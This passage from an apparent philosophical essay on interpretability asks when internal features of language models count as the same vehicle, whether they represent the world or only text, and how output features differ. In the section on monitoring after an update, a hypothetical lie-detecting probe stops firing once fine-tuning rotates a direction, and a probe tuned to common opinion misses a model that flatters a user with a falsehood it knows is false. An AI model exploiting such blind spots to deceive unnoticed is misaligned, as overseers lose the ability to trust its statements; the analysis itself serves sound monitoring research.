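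We identify each occurrence of a direction by its model version *m*, layer *l*, token position *p* and direction *d*. We want to know when (*m*, *l*, *p*, *d*) and (*m*′, *l*′, *p*′, *d*′) are occurrences of the same vehicle, the internal item that carries the content.

Two items can't count as the same vehicle just because they have the same content. "Dog" and "chien" have the same content but are different words, while "bank" is one written word with two contents. A theory that explains content by facts about the vehicle would also be circular if we needed the content to identify the vehicle. The criterion could instead be geometrical (the directions coincide), causal (the same things activate them and the same things respond to them) or historical (one derives from the other). Any criterion has to be transitive, so if *a* is the same vehicle as *b*, and *b* the same as *c*, then *a* must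 be the same as *c*.

### Across layers

The layers of a transformer share one space. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives,

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *g*ₗ(*h*ₗ),

and researchers call this running total the residual stream. If layer 5 adds 2 along some direction and no later layer adds or subtracts anything along it, layer 20 still receives the 2. This is about as clear a case of one vehicle at two layers as there could be, since the later activation is just what remains of the earlier one.

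Later layers often change a feature's direction, though. Suppose the direction that best separates French from other text turns by 10° at each layer, and we use a common rule that two directions match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The direction at layer 5 then matches the one at layer 9 (0.77), which matches the one at layer 13, but the directions at layers 5 and 13 don't match (0.17). Matching under this rule isn't transitive, and being the same vehicle is, so matching can't be what makes two directions the same vehicle, although it may be good evidence that they are. If each layer actually produces its version from the one before, that history is a better reason to call them one vehicle.

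Containing the same information isn't enough for an internal item to carry the same content. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains information about which object someone is looking at, but in a form that a simple decoder can't read. Later stages of the visual system make that information explicit. Similarly, the tokens of a passage already contain the information that it's French before any layer has a direction for French.

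Researchers have also matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers. One such result used a public collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the company's interpretability team told them every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed (the number that determines the random starting weights). Some of the matches may therefore come from the shared starting point rather than from the model.

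A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids comparing separate SAEs. It reads the vectors from several layers at once and rewrites them all using one set of strengths. Each latent has a single strength *f*ᵢ for a token but its own direction in each layer:

*h*ˡ ≈ *b*ˡ + *f*₁*d*₁ˡ + *f*₂*d*₂ˡ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘˡ.

A crosscoder latent can have a very different direction in each layer and still be one latent, because its directions are active on the same tokens in fixed proportions. This handles the drifting French direction well. But suppose that accented letters activate a direction in layer 3, which in turn activates another direction in layer 8 that makes French words more probable. These two are also active on the same tokens, and merging them into one latent frees another for something else. A crosscoder will therefore tend to merge the evidence for French with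 the network's inference from it, and producer-based and consumer-based theories of content disagree about that step.

Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic's researchers used in 2025 to trace computations, read the residual stream at one layer and predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will add to it. Each latent therefore reads at one layer and can write to many, so its effects share a cause as well as occurring together. However, if a direction in layer 8 only responds to one in layer 3, the transcoder can predict the layer 8 direction's effects directly from layer 3, skipping the intermediate step.

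### Across token positions

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the same later weights multiply an activation along a given direction in layer 12 whether the token is a noun or a full stop. This is a good reason to count both occurrences as the same vehicle.

The same direction may represent different things at different token positions. Suppose a direction is equally active at "Paris" and at the full stop in "She left Paris in the spring." At "Paris" it could represent that this word names a place in France. The full stop doesn't name anything, so there it would have to represent something like "this sentence has mentioned a place in France." Similarly, the word "here" refers to different places depending on who says it and where. Labels for latents rarely specify which content is meant. "French places" could mean that the current word names one, that the sentence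 mentions one, or that one is likely to come next.

The choice of token position matters when researchers read activations at only one. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of each place name, and Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement. A probe trained on full stops may behave differently on the third word of a sentence, where there isn't yet a statement to be true or false. An activation's causal role can also depend on its position. Later tokens receive information from earlier ones only through attention, so if no head at a later token attends to the vector at "Paris", the activation there can affect only the prediction of the next token.

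### Separately trained networks

Two networks that people train separately have no shared space, even if they have the same design and learn from the same text. Suppose network A has a two-dimensional residual stream with French along (1, 0) and food along (0, 1). A French recipe has the vector (3, 4). Later layers raise the probability of French words in proportion to the product of this vector with (2, 0), which is

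3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6.

Now turn the whole space by 90°, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*), and turn the weights that read it in the same way. In the resulting network B, French lies along (0, 1) and food along (−1, 0). The recipe has the vector (−4, 3), the reading weights are (0, 2), and the product is

−4 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6.

In general, if *R* is a rotation, *h*′ = *Rh* and *W*′ = *WR*ᵀ, then *W*′*h*′ = *WR*ᵀ*Rh* = *Wh*. If every weight that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated to match, the original and rotated networks give the same output for every text, so they score equally on the training objective.

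The cosine between A's French direction and B's French direction is 0, while A's *food* direction and B's French direction have a cosine of 1. Someone who moved a French probe from B to A without changing it would have a food probe. (Neurons are different, because each passes its own input through a simple function, and a rotation that mixed them would generally change the output. But their order is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network needn't correspond to neuron 12 in another.)

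To compare the networks, a researcher first has to align them. She could run the same texts through both, find the rotation that best maps A's vectors onto B's, and apply it to A's French direction. She also has to check the alignment on other texts. If she allowed all linear maps and not just rotations, a perfect fit on 768 texts would be no evidence that the networks correspond, because in 768 dimensions some linear map takes any 768 independent vectors exactly onto any other 768.

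### Churchland's state spaces

Philosophers had a similar dispute about people. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a space, such as a space of faces whose dimensions are the features we use to tell faces apart. This is a version of the reply to holism that settles for similar rather than identical content. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) objects that positions are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, and Churchland's geometry doesn't determine how much this difference affects the similarity of their concepts of Nebraska.

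Churchland replied in 1998 that work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell was "a decisive answer". In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compared networks by the distances between their internal states. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between each pair of resulting vectors within each network, and checked whether inputs that were far apart in one network were also far apart in the other. This works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. They found that networks trained on the same categorization task developed similar internal states even when their inputs used different encodings.

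Neuroscientists adopted the same idea for comparing brains with models, where no list matches model units to recording channels. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, present it as a way around this problem. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a table of distances leaves out what individual neurons do.

It also solves the rotation problem. In network A, a French passage at (3, 0) and a passage about food at (0, 4) are 5 apart. In network B they are at (0, 3) and (−4, 0), so their directions are different, but they are still 5 apart.

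Fodor and Lepore don't think this answers their objection, because the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of Churchland's semantic space are properties like nose width. Laakso and Cottrell explain how two creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states, but concluding that the creatures have similar thoughts also requires an argument that similar states have similar contents. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are quite animate. Their concepts of a rock would match on every shared dimension, but it's doubtful that the concepts would be similar.

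They're right about the gap, which Landau and Keren also found in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If all the test texts were either accented French or unaccented English, a network that tracks accents and a network that tracks French could produce the same table of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly argue that similarity analysis can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism when they compare deep networks with primate visual systems. Townsend (2023), who extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test several philosophical accounts on small face-recognition networks, found that the relations among the categories could vary from one network to another. Researchers also haven't agreed on one measure of similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing ones.

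But we can use Laakso and Cottrell's method without accepting Churchland's theory of content. Distances can show whether two layers are worth aligning, and alignment can show which direction in B to examine. We can then ask what activates that direction and what later layers do with it, as we would for any unit. So the method helps us find the corresponding vehicle in another model, but it compares whole layers, and two layers with very similar distances overall might still differ in the one direction a researcher cares about.

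### One model, several sparse autoencoders

Comparing SAEs trained on the same model should be easier, because the activation space stays the same. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. Each SAE latent has two directions, one that determines when it is active and one that it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the latents one to one, once for each direction, to maximize the average cosine. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

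Other measures are looser. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that another SAE contains a latent with a similar reconstruction direction to a given latent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so two latents pointing in exactly opposite directions would match, although one adds what the other subtracts. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied *k*, the number of latents that can be active on a token.

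| Source | SAEs compared | Agreement across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | *k* = 64 | about 64% stable |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | *k* = 128 | about 56% stable |
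| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | *k* = 256 | almost none stable |

The figures come from different models and measures, so they aren't directly comparable. They also depend heavily on the SAEs' training settings. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an older kind of sparsity penalty also overlapped more. A low figure is therefore weak evidence that the model itself lacks definite features.

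Latents that don't recur across SAEs can still look interpretable. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The latent matched to it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one.

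Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones fired less often, and 38.9% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But together, the unstable latents from different SAEs covered largely the same part of the space.

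Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional subspace, and one SAE has latents along its three axes. Another SAE has a latent along (1, 1, 1)/√3, whose cosine with each axis is 0.58. Under the 0.7 rule this latent has no match, although it lies entirely within the space that the first SAE's latents span. The better candidate for the vehicle is then the subspace, and the two SAEs' latents point in different directions within it. Even with only one SAE, a researcher can estimate which latents to distrust. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used six statistics from a single training run to predict which latents were stable and scored 0.869 (chance is 0.5), while firing frequency alone scored 0.610.

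Adding latents causes a further problem called feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for French, while a larger one has separate latents for French recipes and French news. Let **u**, **v** and **w** be perpendicular unit vectors for French, recipes and news. If the larger SAE's latents lie along **u** + **v** and **u** + **w**, each has a cosine of 0.71 with **u**, but their cosine with each other is 0.5. Under the 0.7 rule, both are the same as the old French latent but not the same as each other.

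Williams and colleagues argue that splitting is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study both cells and organs without asking which is the real level, and different decompositions of a network may likewise suit different purposes. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a set of latents as a useful way to divide up the space rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Mallory now accepts, for a different reason, that two vehicles in one system can have the same content.

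This pluralism seems right about SAEs, within limits set by the network. If later layers respond only to the total strength along **u**, they treat French recipes and French news alike, and the split is due to the SAE. If they respond differently to **u** + **v** and **u** + **w** in ways that the separate effects of **u**, **v** and **w** don't explain, the narrower latents correspond to something the network does. A researcher can test this by changing one latent at a time.

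### Monitoring after an update

Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights, so the new version inherits the old one's axes. It is therefore reasonable to look for an old direction in the same place, but further training can rotate the direction or change what responds to it.

Researchers can train one crosscoder on both versions, giving each latent a direction in the old model and another in the new one. If the old model's direction has length zero, the latent appears to be something that fine-tuning created. The usual sparsity penalty can produce this result by mistake. Suppose a latent has strength 1 on some token, and the true length of its direction is *a*. The crosscoder chooses a length *x* to minimize

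(*a* − *x*)² + λ*x*,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is *x* = *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a direction of length 1 in the new model shrinks to 0.75, and a direction of length 0.2 in the old model disappears. The latent looks new, although the old model had it at a fifth of the strength.

Suppose a company has a probe that detects when its model is stating something it takes to be false. Such statements produce a strength of 5 along the probe's direction, and the probe raises an alarm above 3. An update then turns the direction the model uses for such statements by 60°. The same statements now produce 5 × cos 60° = 2.5 along the probe's direction, so the probe misses all of them. The company will see fewer alarms, as it would if the update had made the model more honest.

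The direction can also stay the same while its role in the model changes. Fodor and Lepore imagine some neurons whose activity makes an animal flee, then add more neurons around them without changing the original connections. In the larger brain, the same activity needn't cause flight or have any function at all. Likewise, after fine-tuning, the probe might still separate true statements from false ones even though the model's assertions now depend on something else.

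Evidence that a direction represented falsehood in one version isn't yet evidence about the next, even if the probe hasn't changed. The company could run both versions on the same labelled statements, which would reveal the 60° turn. To find out whether the new version still uses the direction, it would also have to repeat the interventions. Until it runs these tests, it knows only that the old model had such a direction and that the new one started from its weights.

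## Do language model features represent the world or only text?

Suppose the company repeats its tests and the probe passes them all. The direction it monitors might track which statements are true, which ones most people believe, or which ones resemble sentences in the training text. These are causally linked, because facts help shape what people believe and beliefs help shape what they write.

People see the Golden Gate Bridge or hear about it, form beliefs about it, and write some of them down. A language model receives their writing as tokens, and the tokens activate a unit. The tokens are a proximal (near) cause of the activation, and the bridge is a distal (remote) one. The unit carries some information about every link in this chain, and the problem of choosing which link it represents is known as the distality problem.

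For some units, it matters little whether we say they represent the world or only text. Being in French is a property of text, so a unit for French is about text on any view. A unit that fires on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge most naturally means "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge". That describes the passage, though it can't be stated without mentioning the bridge. If the bridge fell down, the unit's firing on an old guidebook would still be correct. The harder cases are states whose correctness would depend on the world itself, such as one that gives the bridge's length.

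Fodor's test, which asks what would still activate a unit if certain connections broke, tends to favour the view that the unit represents tokens. Dretske's point that many inputs can have one effect counts against this view. If a state takes the same value after "2.7 kilometres", "nearly 9,000 feet" and a sentence in a Japanese guidebook, all giving the length of the same bridge, no particular token explains the shared value. But the passages have in common both the bridge's actual length and what their writers believed it to be, and the example doesn't show which of these the state represents.

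Theories based on consumers have a clearer answer for animals. In a 1980 study by Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler, monkeys ran into trees on hearing one alarm call, looked up on hearing another and looked down on hearing a third. According to *teleosemantics*, one such theory, the first call represents a leopard because running into a tree helps the monkey survive when a leopard is near. It doesn't represent the caller's fright, since climbing a tree is no use against that. In a language model, the later layers respond to a state by changing the probabilities of tokens. What counts as success for this response depends on how people trained the model, so most of the argument has been about training.

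### Grounding in the world

The fullest defence of the view that language model features can have content about the world is *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which Coelho Mollo and Millière published in its final form in February 2026. The title adapts a problem from Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except what users read into them, if the program only relates symbols to other symbols. The same question applies to a language model, which relates vectors to other vectors.

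Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people have run together five things under the name "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a sensory representation, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what another speaker means by the word |
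| Epistemic | stored information about dogs, as in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. An image of a dog needs its own connection to dogs, and so does an entry in a database. Agreement between two speakers doesn't help unless at least one of them already means something by their words. They allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may be just their role in inference.

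On their account, referential grounding has two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing in the world, possibly through a long and indirect chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium, because they learned of it from others who had the right contact with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as a further link in this chain. They concede that a model differs substantially from a person because it depends entirely on other people's reports. This difference matters because the uranium example shows that *some* of a thinker's representations can be indirect, but not that all of them can be.

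The second condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success at that depends only on text. So they look for an ultimate function, one that concerns the world and that the model performs by predicting tokens, and propose two ways training could establish one.

The first is preference tuning, or training on people's ratings, which Williams also thinks can give a model tasks that involve getting facts right. If judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. Internal states that helped produce accurate answers then persist because those answers matched the world.

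Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this route covers only domains in which somebody rewarded accuracy. If the judges compared answers about medicine but never about bridges, a state corresponding to bridge lengths would presumably get no worldly function from their comparisons.

Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training made the difference between having content and having none, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, because many simple animals have states that are about things, and a system could produce impressive output without any such states. Their reply seems right, but it implies that two models could give nearly identical answers about bridges even though only one of them has states that are about bridges.

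The second route, which they defend more tentatively, is pre-training, the stage in which the model learns only to predict text. Each situation can be described in many ways. For example, 25 bridges form 300 pairs, and if writers have 20 ways of saying which bridge in a pair is longer, there are 6,000 possible true sentences, all determined by just 25 lengths. A network that stored the lengths would need much less capacity than one that stored the sentences, so training should favour storing the lengths.

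Their main evidence that this happens is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves. They expect it only in limited domains and think it is most plausible where formal rules generate the text.

### What text prediction rewards

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the same teleosemantic account but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that language models do not easily meet the condition about selection. On this view, their activation vectors and features represent co-occurrence statistics before fine-tuning, that is, which expressions tend to appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of a model's answers.

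Training a system only to predict tokens doesn't restrict its states to being about tokens. The objective determines what counts as success for the whole system, and the parts can contribute to that success by tracking all sorts of other things. For example, evolution selected frogs for leaving descendants, but nobody thinks that the state that triggers a frog's tongue is about descendants. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) comes close to making the bad argument that a system trained this way can have states only about tokens. It claims that, since models learn to predict tokens from start to finish, any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens.

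There is a better argument, and the bridges help to show it. Suppose that for 270 of the 300 pairs most writers name the longer bridge, and for the other 30 most writers name the shorter one, perhaps because it's more famous. In every pair, 80% of writers give the majority answer. Now compare three networks that have to predict which bridge a writer will name. One keeps track of neither the lengths nor the majority's opinion, and guesses. One keeps track of which bridge is really longer. A writer will name that bridge with probability

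0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

so 0.74 is the best probability for the network to give it. The third keeps track of which bridge most writers call longer, and gives that one 0.8.

| What the network keeps track of | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.693 |
| Which bridge is longer | 0.573 |
| Which bridge most writers call longer | 0.500 |

Tracking the truth helps, but less than tracking common opinion does. A network that already tracks opinion gains nothing by also tracking the truth, because in this example the truth affects what people write only through what most of them think. On the 30 pairs that people get wrong, the truth-tracking network does worse than guessing (a loss of 1.14, compared with 0.69).

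On a theory like Millikan's, the French unit represents French rather than accented letters because its benefit disappeared on accented Spanish. By the same reasoning, a state that tracks length seems to represent what writers think about length rather than length itself, because its benefit disappears when writers are wrong. This supports the claim that pre-training doesn't select for information about the world as such, but it suggests that the content is common opinion, which comes earlier in the causal chain than co-occurrence statistics.

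It also explains why board games are the best case for the pre-training route. A list of legal Othello moves contains no false information about the game, so a state that helps prediction by tracking what the text implies about the board also tracks the board itself.

Limited capacity complicates the argument. If people only overestimate the length of famous bridges, a "reputed length" for each bridge could fit all 300 majority opinions, and these 25 numbers would help a network predict text better than the real lengths. But if the 30 mistakes are scattered, no single ordering fits all the opinions. The solution that uses the least capacity may then be to store the 25 real lengths plus a list of exceptions, and the real lengths would explain most of the network's success. So pre-training can favour states that track the world when the world is the simplest explanation of what people write.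 This seems reasonable to expect in geography and much less likely for, say, the motives of politicians.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different reason for thinking that models represent only text. On its account, models learn that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital", which is a pattern in how people write about the world. Understanding truth requires going from the sentence "Paris is in France" to whether Paris *is* in France, and models can't do this because everything they receive is, in effect, in quotation marks. Models do receive only text, but people receive only stimulation of their sense organs, and it doesn't follow that people's thoughts are about that stimulation. The argument needs some further difference between models and people.

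### Borrowing from the raters

Whether preference tuning removes the difficulty depends on how the raters judge answers. Raters who look up the lengths will favour the longer bridge on all 300 pairs, even when most writers would name the other. Raters who answer from memory will mostly share the common mistakes, and training on their preferences will reinforce those mistakes.

The claim that fine-tuning redirects content towards human beliefs has some force even when raters are careful. If their reference book has a misprint about a bridge, the reward follows the misprint, because the weights always change in response to a judgement about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. By contrast, whether a frog gets a meal depends on the fly, whatever anyone believes about it.

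But a schoolchild's marks also depend on what her teacher believes. If the teacher thinks whales are fish and marks accordingly, the child ends up with a false belief about whales. It would be strange to say she has a true belief about her teacher's opinions instead. So a learner's representations aren't about someone's beliefs just because those beliefs controlled the feedback.

We say this about the child partly because she has other dealings with the world, and Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks the comparison with models fails for this reason. A child has met cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to a connection she already has. A cat tracking a mouse has a similar connection without words. A language model starts with words related to other words. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics is credible for creatures that evolution selected for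 feeding and fleeing, but loses its force when applied to systems selected for linguistic adequacy. The only link such a system has to the world comes from human raters.

Borrowing alone can't be the problem, since everyone does it with "uranium". The stronger objection is that people can borrow because they have already connected other words to things, which a text-only model hasn't done. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that a model doesn't need to have done this as long as the two conditions hold. The disagreement is then about whether a chain of testimony can connect words to the world for someone who has only testimony, and it's hard to find an uncontroversial human case to test this on.

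Cojocariu also holds that grounding is something organisms achieve in experience, and that animals without language connect to the world without having representations. On that view the frog's state has no content either, so the view rejects the distality problem instead of choosing which link in the causal chain the state represents. Someone who thinks the sciences are right to attribute content to frogs needs a separate reason to deny it to networks.

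Some training doesn't rely on raters. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, the reward depends on what happens when the code runs. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which developers train on images, language, body states and movements together. They think at least some states in these systems persist because those states help choose actions that have the intended result.

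On their account, adding images or a body doesn't by itself produce content about the world. The image model CLIP is rewarded in training only for correctly matching pictures with captions. In some systems that accept pictures, developers freeze an existing language model's weights and train only a mapping from a visual component into the model, so the language model's states keep whatever content they had.

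### Words that mean something and units that may not

If Grindrod is right about how a language model's words get their meaning, a model's writing "The bridge is 2.7 kilometres long" is weak evidence that any unit inside it represents a bridge. Grindrod asks whether models without beliefs or intentions could still use words meaningfully, and considers the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished people who know a name's bearer, and so keep the name's use tied to it, from people who pick the name up from them. On a view of this kind, a model belongs to the second group. It can use the name "Golden Gate Bridge" but can't help maintain the practice of using that name for the bridge. Its words would be about the bridge even if every unit in the model represented co-occurrence statistics.

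*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies this because it holds that meaning requires the right intentions. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks about the possible routes, forms a belief about which is right, and answers because she wants to communicate that belief. The paper argues that a model does none of this. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a milder worry, that reference inherited from past use is too thin if it consists only of a chain from an output back through the training data to some person and an object. This dispute is about what a model's sentences mean, and interpretability researchers can mostly stay out of it as long as they don't use those meanings to label the model's units.

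Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model like a scientific model and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed. This also doesn't settle what the model's individual features represent, because part of a model can represent something different from the whole. For example, a company's forecasting model represents its future sales, but one of the model's variables may represent the weather.

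Søgaard's question is closer to the units. He asks whether the patterns that language models learn support reference, which critics who call the models "syntax all the way down" dispute. He thinks these critics can't plausibly mean that the models have memorised their training text, because most are too small for that. His evidence that separately learned vector spaces line up across languages shows that they capture a shared structure. But French and Japanese writers share both a world and many opinions about it, so the structure could come from either.

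Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objections that text-only input cuts a model off from the world and that a next-word predictor can't represent the world because it wasn't trained to. They require internal states to carry information about something and to cause the model's outputs. This is easier to check than a history of selection, and pre-trained models can meet it. But it isn't strict enough to solve the distality problem, because it can't settle whether a state represents real lengths or reputed ones. A state that tracks reputed lengths also carries information about real lengths, since the two agree on nine pairs in ten, and it affects the output in the same way whichever we say it represents.

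### Cases where the text is wrong

For most inputs, we can explain a model's behaviour equally well by taking its features to represent the world or only text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* goes further and argues that, at least in the case of understanding, a system can have competence relevant to the world without states directed at the world. If so, correct answers to questions about bridges don't show that a model represents bridges. The informative inputs are those for which the facts, common opinion and word statistics favour different answers.

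Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict which of two bridges is longer from a model's activations, using only the 270 pairs on which writers are mostly right, and then tests it on the other 30. If the probe gives the true order on those 30, the model has a state that tracks length better than most of its sources do, perhaps because it inferred length from other facts, such as the number of towers or the time it takes to walk across. If the probe gives the majority's order, the state tracks opinion. The researcher would then have to change the state and check whether the model's answers about length, walking time and construction all shift accordingly. They should if the state represents length or reputed length, but if it only reflects how often a bridge's name occurs near "longest", the change should affect little beyond that word.

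In a second comparison, which concerns preference tuning, raters who look up the answers correct the model on 15 of the 30 pairs. If it improves only on those 15, it has learned the raters' answers. If it also improves on the other 15, for instance because it now gives less weight to fame, the training has strengthened something that tracks length, and the raters' beliefs about particular pairs can't explain that improvement.

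Failing these tests wouldn't prove that a model represents only text. Where every source is wrong, a text-only model will be wrong too, but so will people who rely on the same sources, and we say those people are mistaken about the world. Passing the tests wouldn't quite settle the matter for Coelho Mollo and Millière either. They imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but, by extraordinary luck, has exactly the same weights as a model that has also had preference tuning. As with the random file that matched a trained network, no experiment on the weights could tell the two apart. Yet states grounded by preference tuning in the second model would have no grounding in the first. On their account, a researcher also needs the training record, and she can get some of it by running the same 30 pairs through versions of the model saved before and after tuning.

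The equivalent test for the company's truth probe is a set of popular falsehoods. If the direction follows common opinion, the probe will score "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" as true. The alarm would then not go off when a model repeated the claim to please a user, even if the model's other states and written reasoning showed that it had the correct information.

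## Features that direct output rather than describe input

The contents considered so far have all been descriptions, such as "this passage is French" or "this bridge is longer than that one." But some features of a language model are easier to characterise by what they make the model write than by what makes them active. If such a feature has content, that content may be more like an instruction than a description.

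### Direction of fit

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but the man has taken margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he can correct it by going back for the butter, whereas the detective's mistake is in his list, so he can correct it by crossing out a word. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list has descriptive content because it is supposed to fit what happens, and the shopper's list has directive content because what happens is supposed to fit it. The two lists could be identical, so you can't tell which kind of content a vehicle has by examining it on its own.

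Simple signals often seem to have both descriptive and directive content. In 1995 Millikan named them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that the chicks are to come and eat it. Purely descriptive states affect behavior only when something combines them with a goal. Someone who believes there is a river nearby may fish, swim or turn back, depending on what she wants.

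Shea distinguishes the two kinds roughly by asking why a state's match with some condition helps the system. The content is directive if the match helps because the state brings the condition about, and descriptive if it helps because the system can take account of a condition that holds anyway. In Shea's toy vehicle, the register *r* is descriptive. It matches the distance travelled, and the vehicle uses it to set its speed. The register *t* is directive, since it matches the place where the vehicle stops only because *t* makes it stop there.

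The French unit could be a pushmi-pullyu with the content "there are accented letters here, so make French words more probable". But this has the same drawback as the functional-role content "accents, so expect French", because under either one the unit makes no mistake when it fires on a Spanish recipe. To call that firing an error, we would still have to argue that the descriptive half of the content is "this is French".

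### Latents known by the tokens they promote

The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation vector by a separate list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary to give that token a score. Tokens with higher scores are more probable. Researchers can multiply a latent's direction by the same lists to see which tokens it promotes, a method called the logit lens.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used it to separate input features from output features. They took 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all, and listed the 20 tokens that each latent promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral words "In my experience," and strongly boosted the latent. They then took the best-ranked token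 on the list and calculated

*p* × (1 − *r*/*V*),

where *p* is the token's probability, *r* its rank and *V* the size of the vocabulary. The output score is how much the boost raises this quantity.

In the first half of each network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in between mostly scored low on both.

Two of their examples show the difference. A latent in layer 8 is active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers boosted it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". This fits the latent meaning "the current word is *primary*", because later layers would then continue as they do after that word. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting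 it made the model write about hair. So boosting a description of a word tends to produce what follows the word, while boosting an instruction to write it produces the word itself. A few latents scored fairly high on both tests, and some of these behaved more like descriptions. For example, boosting one that mainly promoted "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then steered with only the latents that had output scores of at least 0.1. They evaluated the results with AxBench, a test of steering methods that combines ratings of whether the text includes the intended concept, is fluent and follows the user's instructions.

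| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement over the scores reported in AxBench. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run, the gain is about 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The filtered average leaves out the latents that failed the test, so it shows that the output score helps predict which latents will steer, but not that every concept has a good latent.

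Other researchers agree that a latent's activity is a poor guide to its effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour. Latents in late layers don't always have an effect either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of latents that didn't respond at any steering strength tested rose from 2.7% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36.

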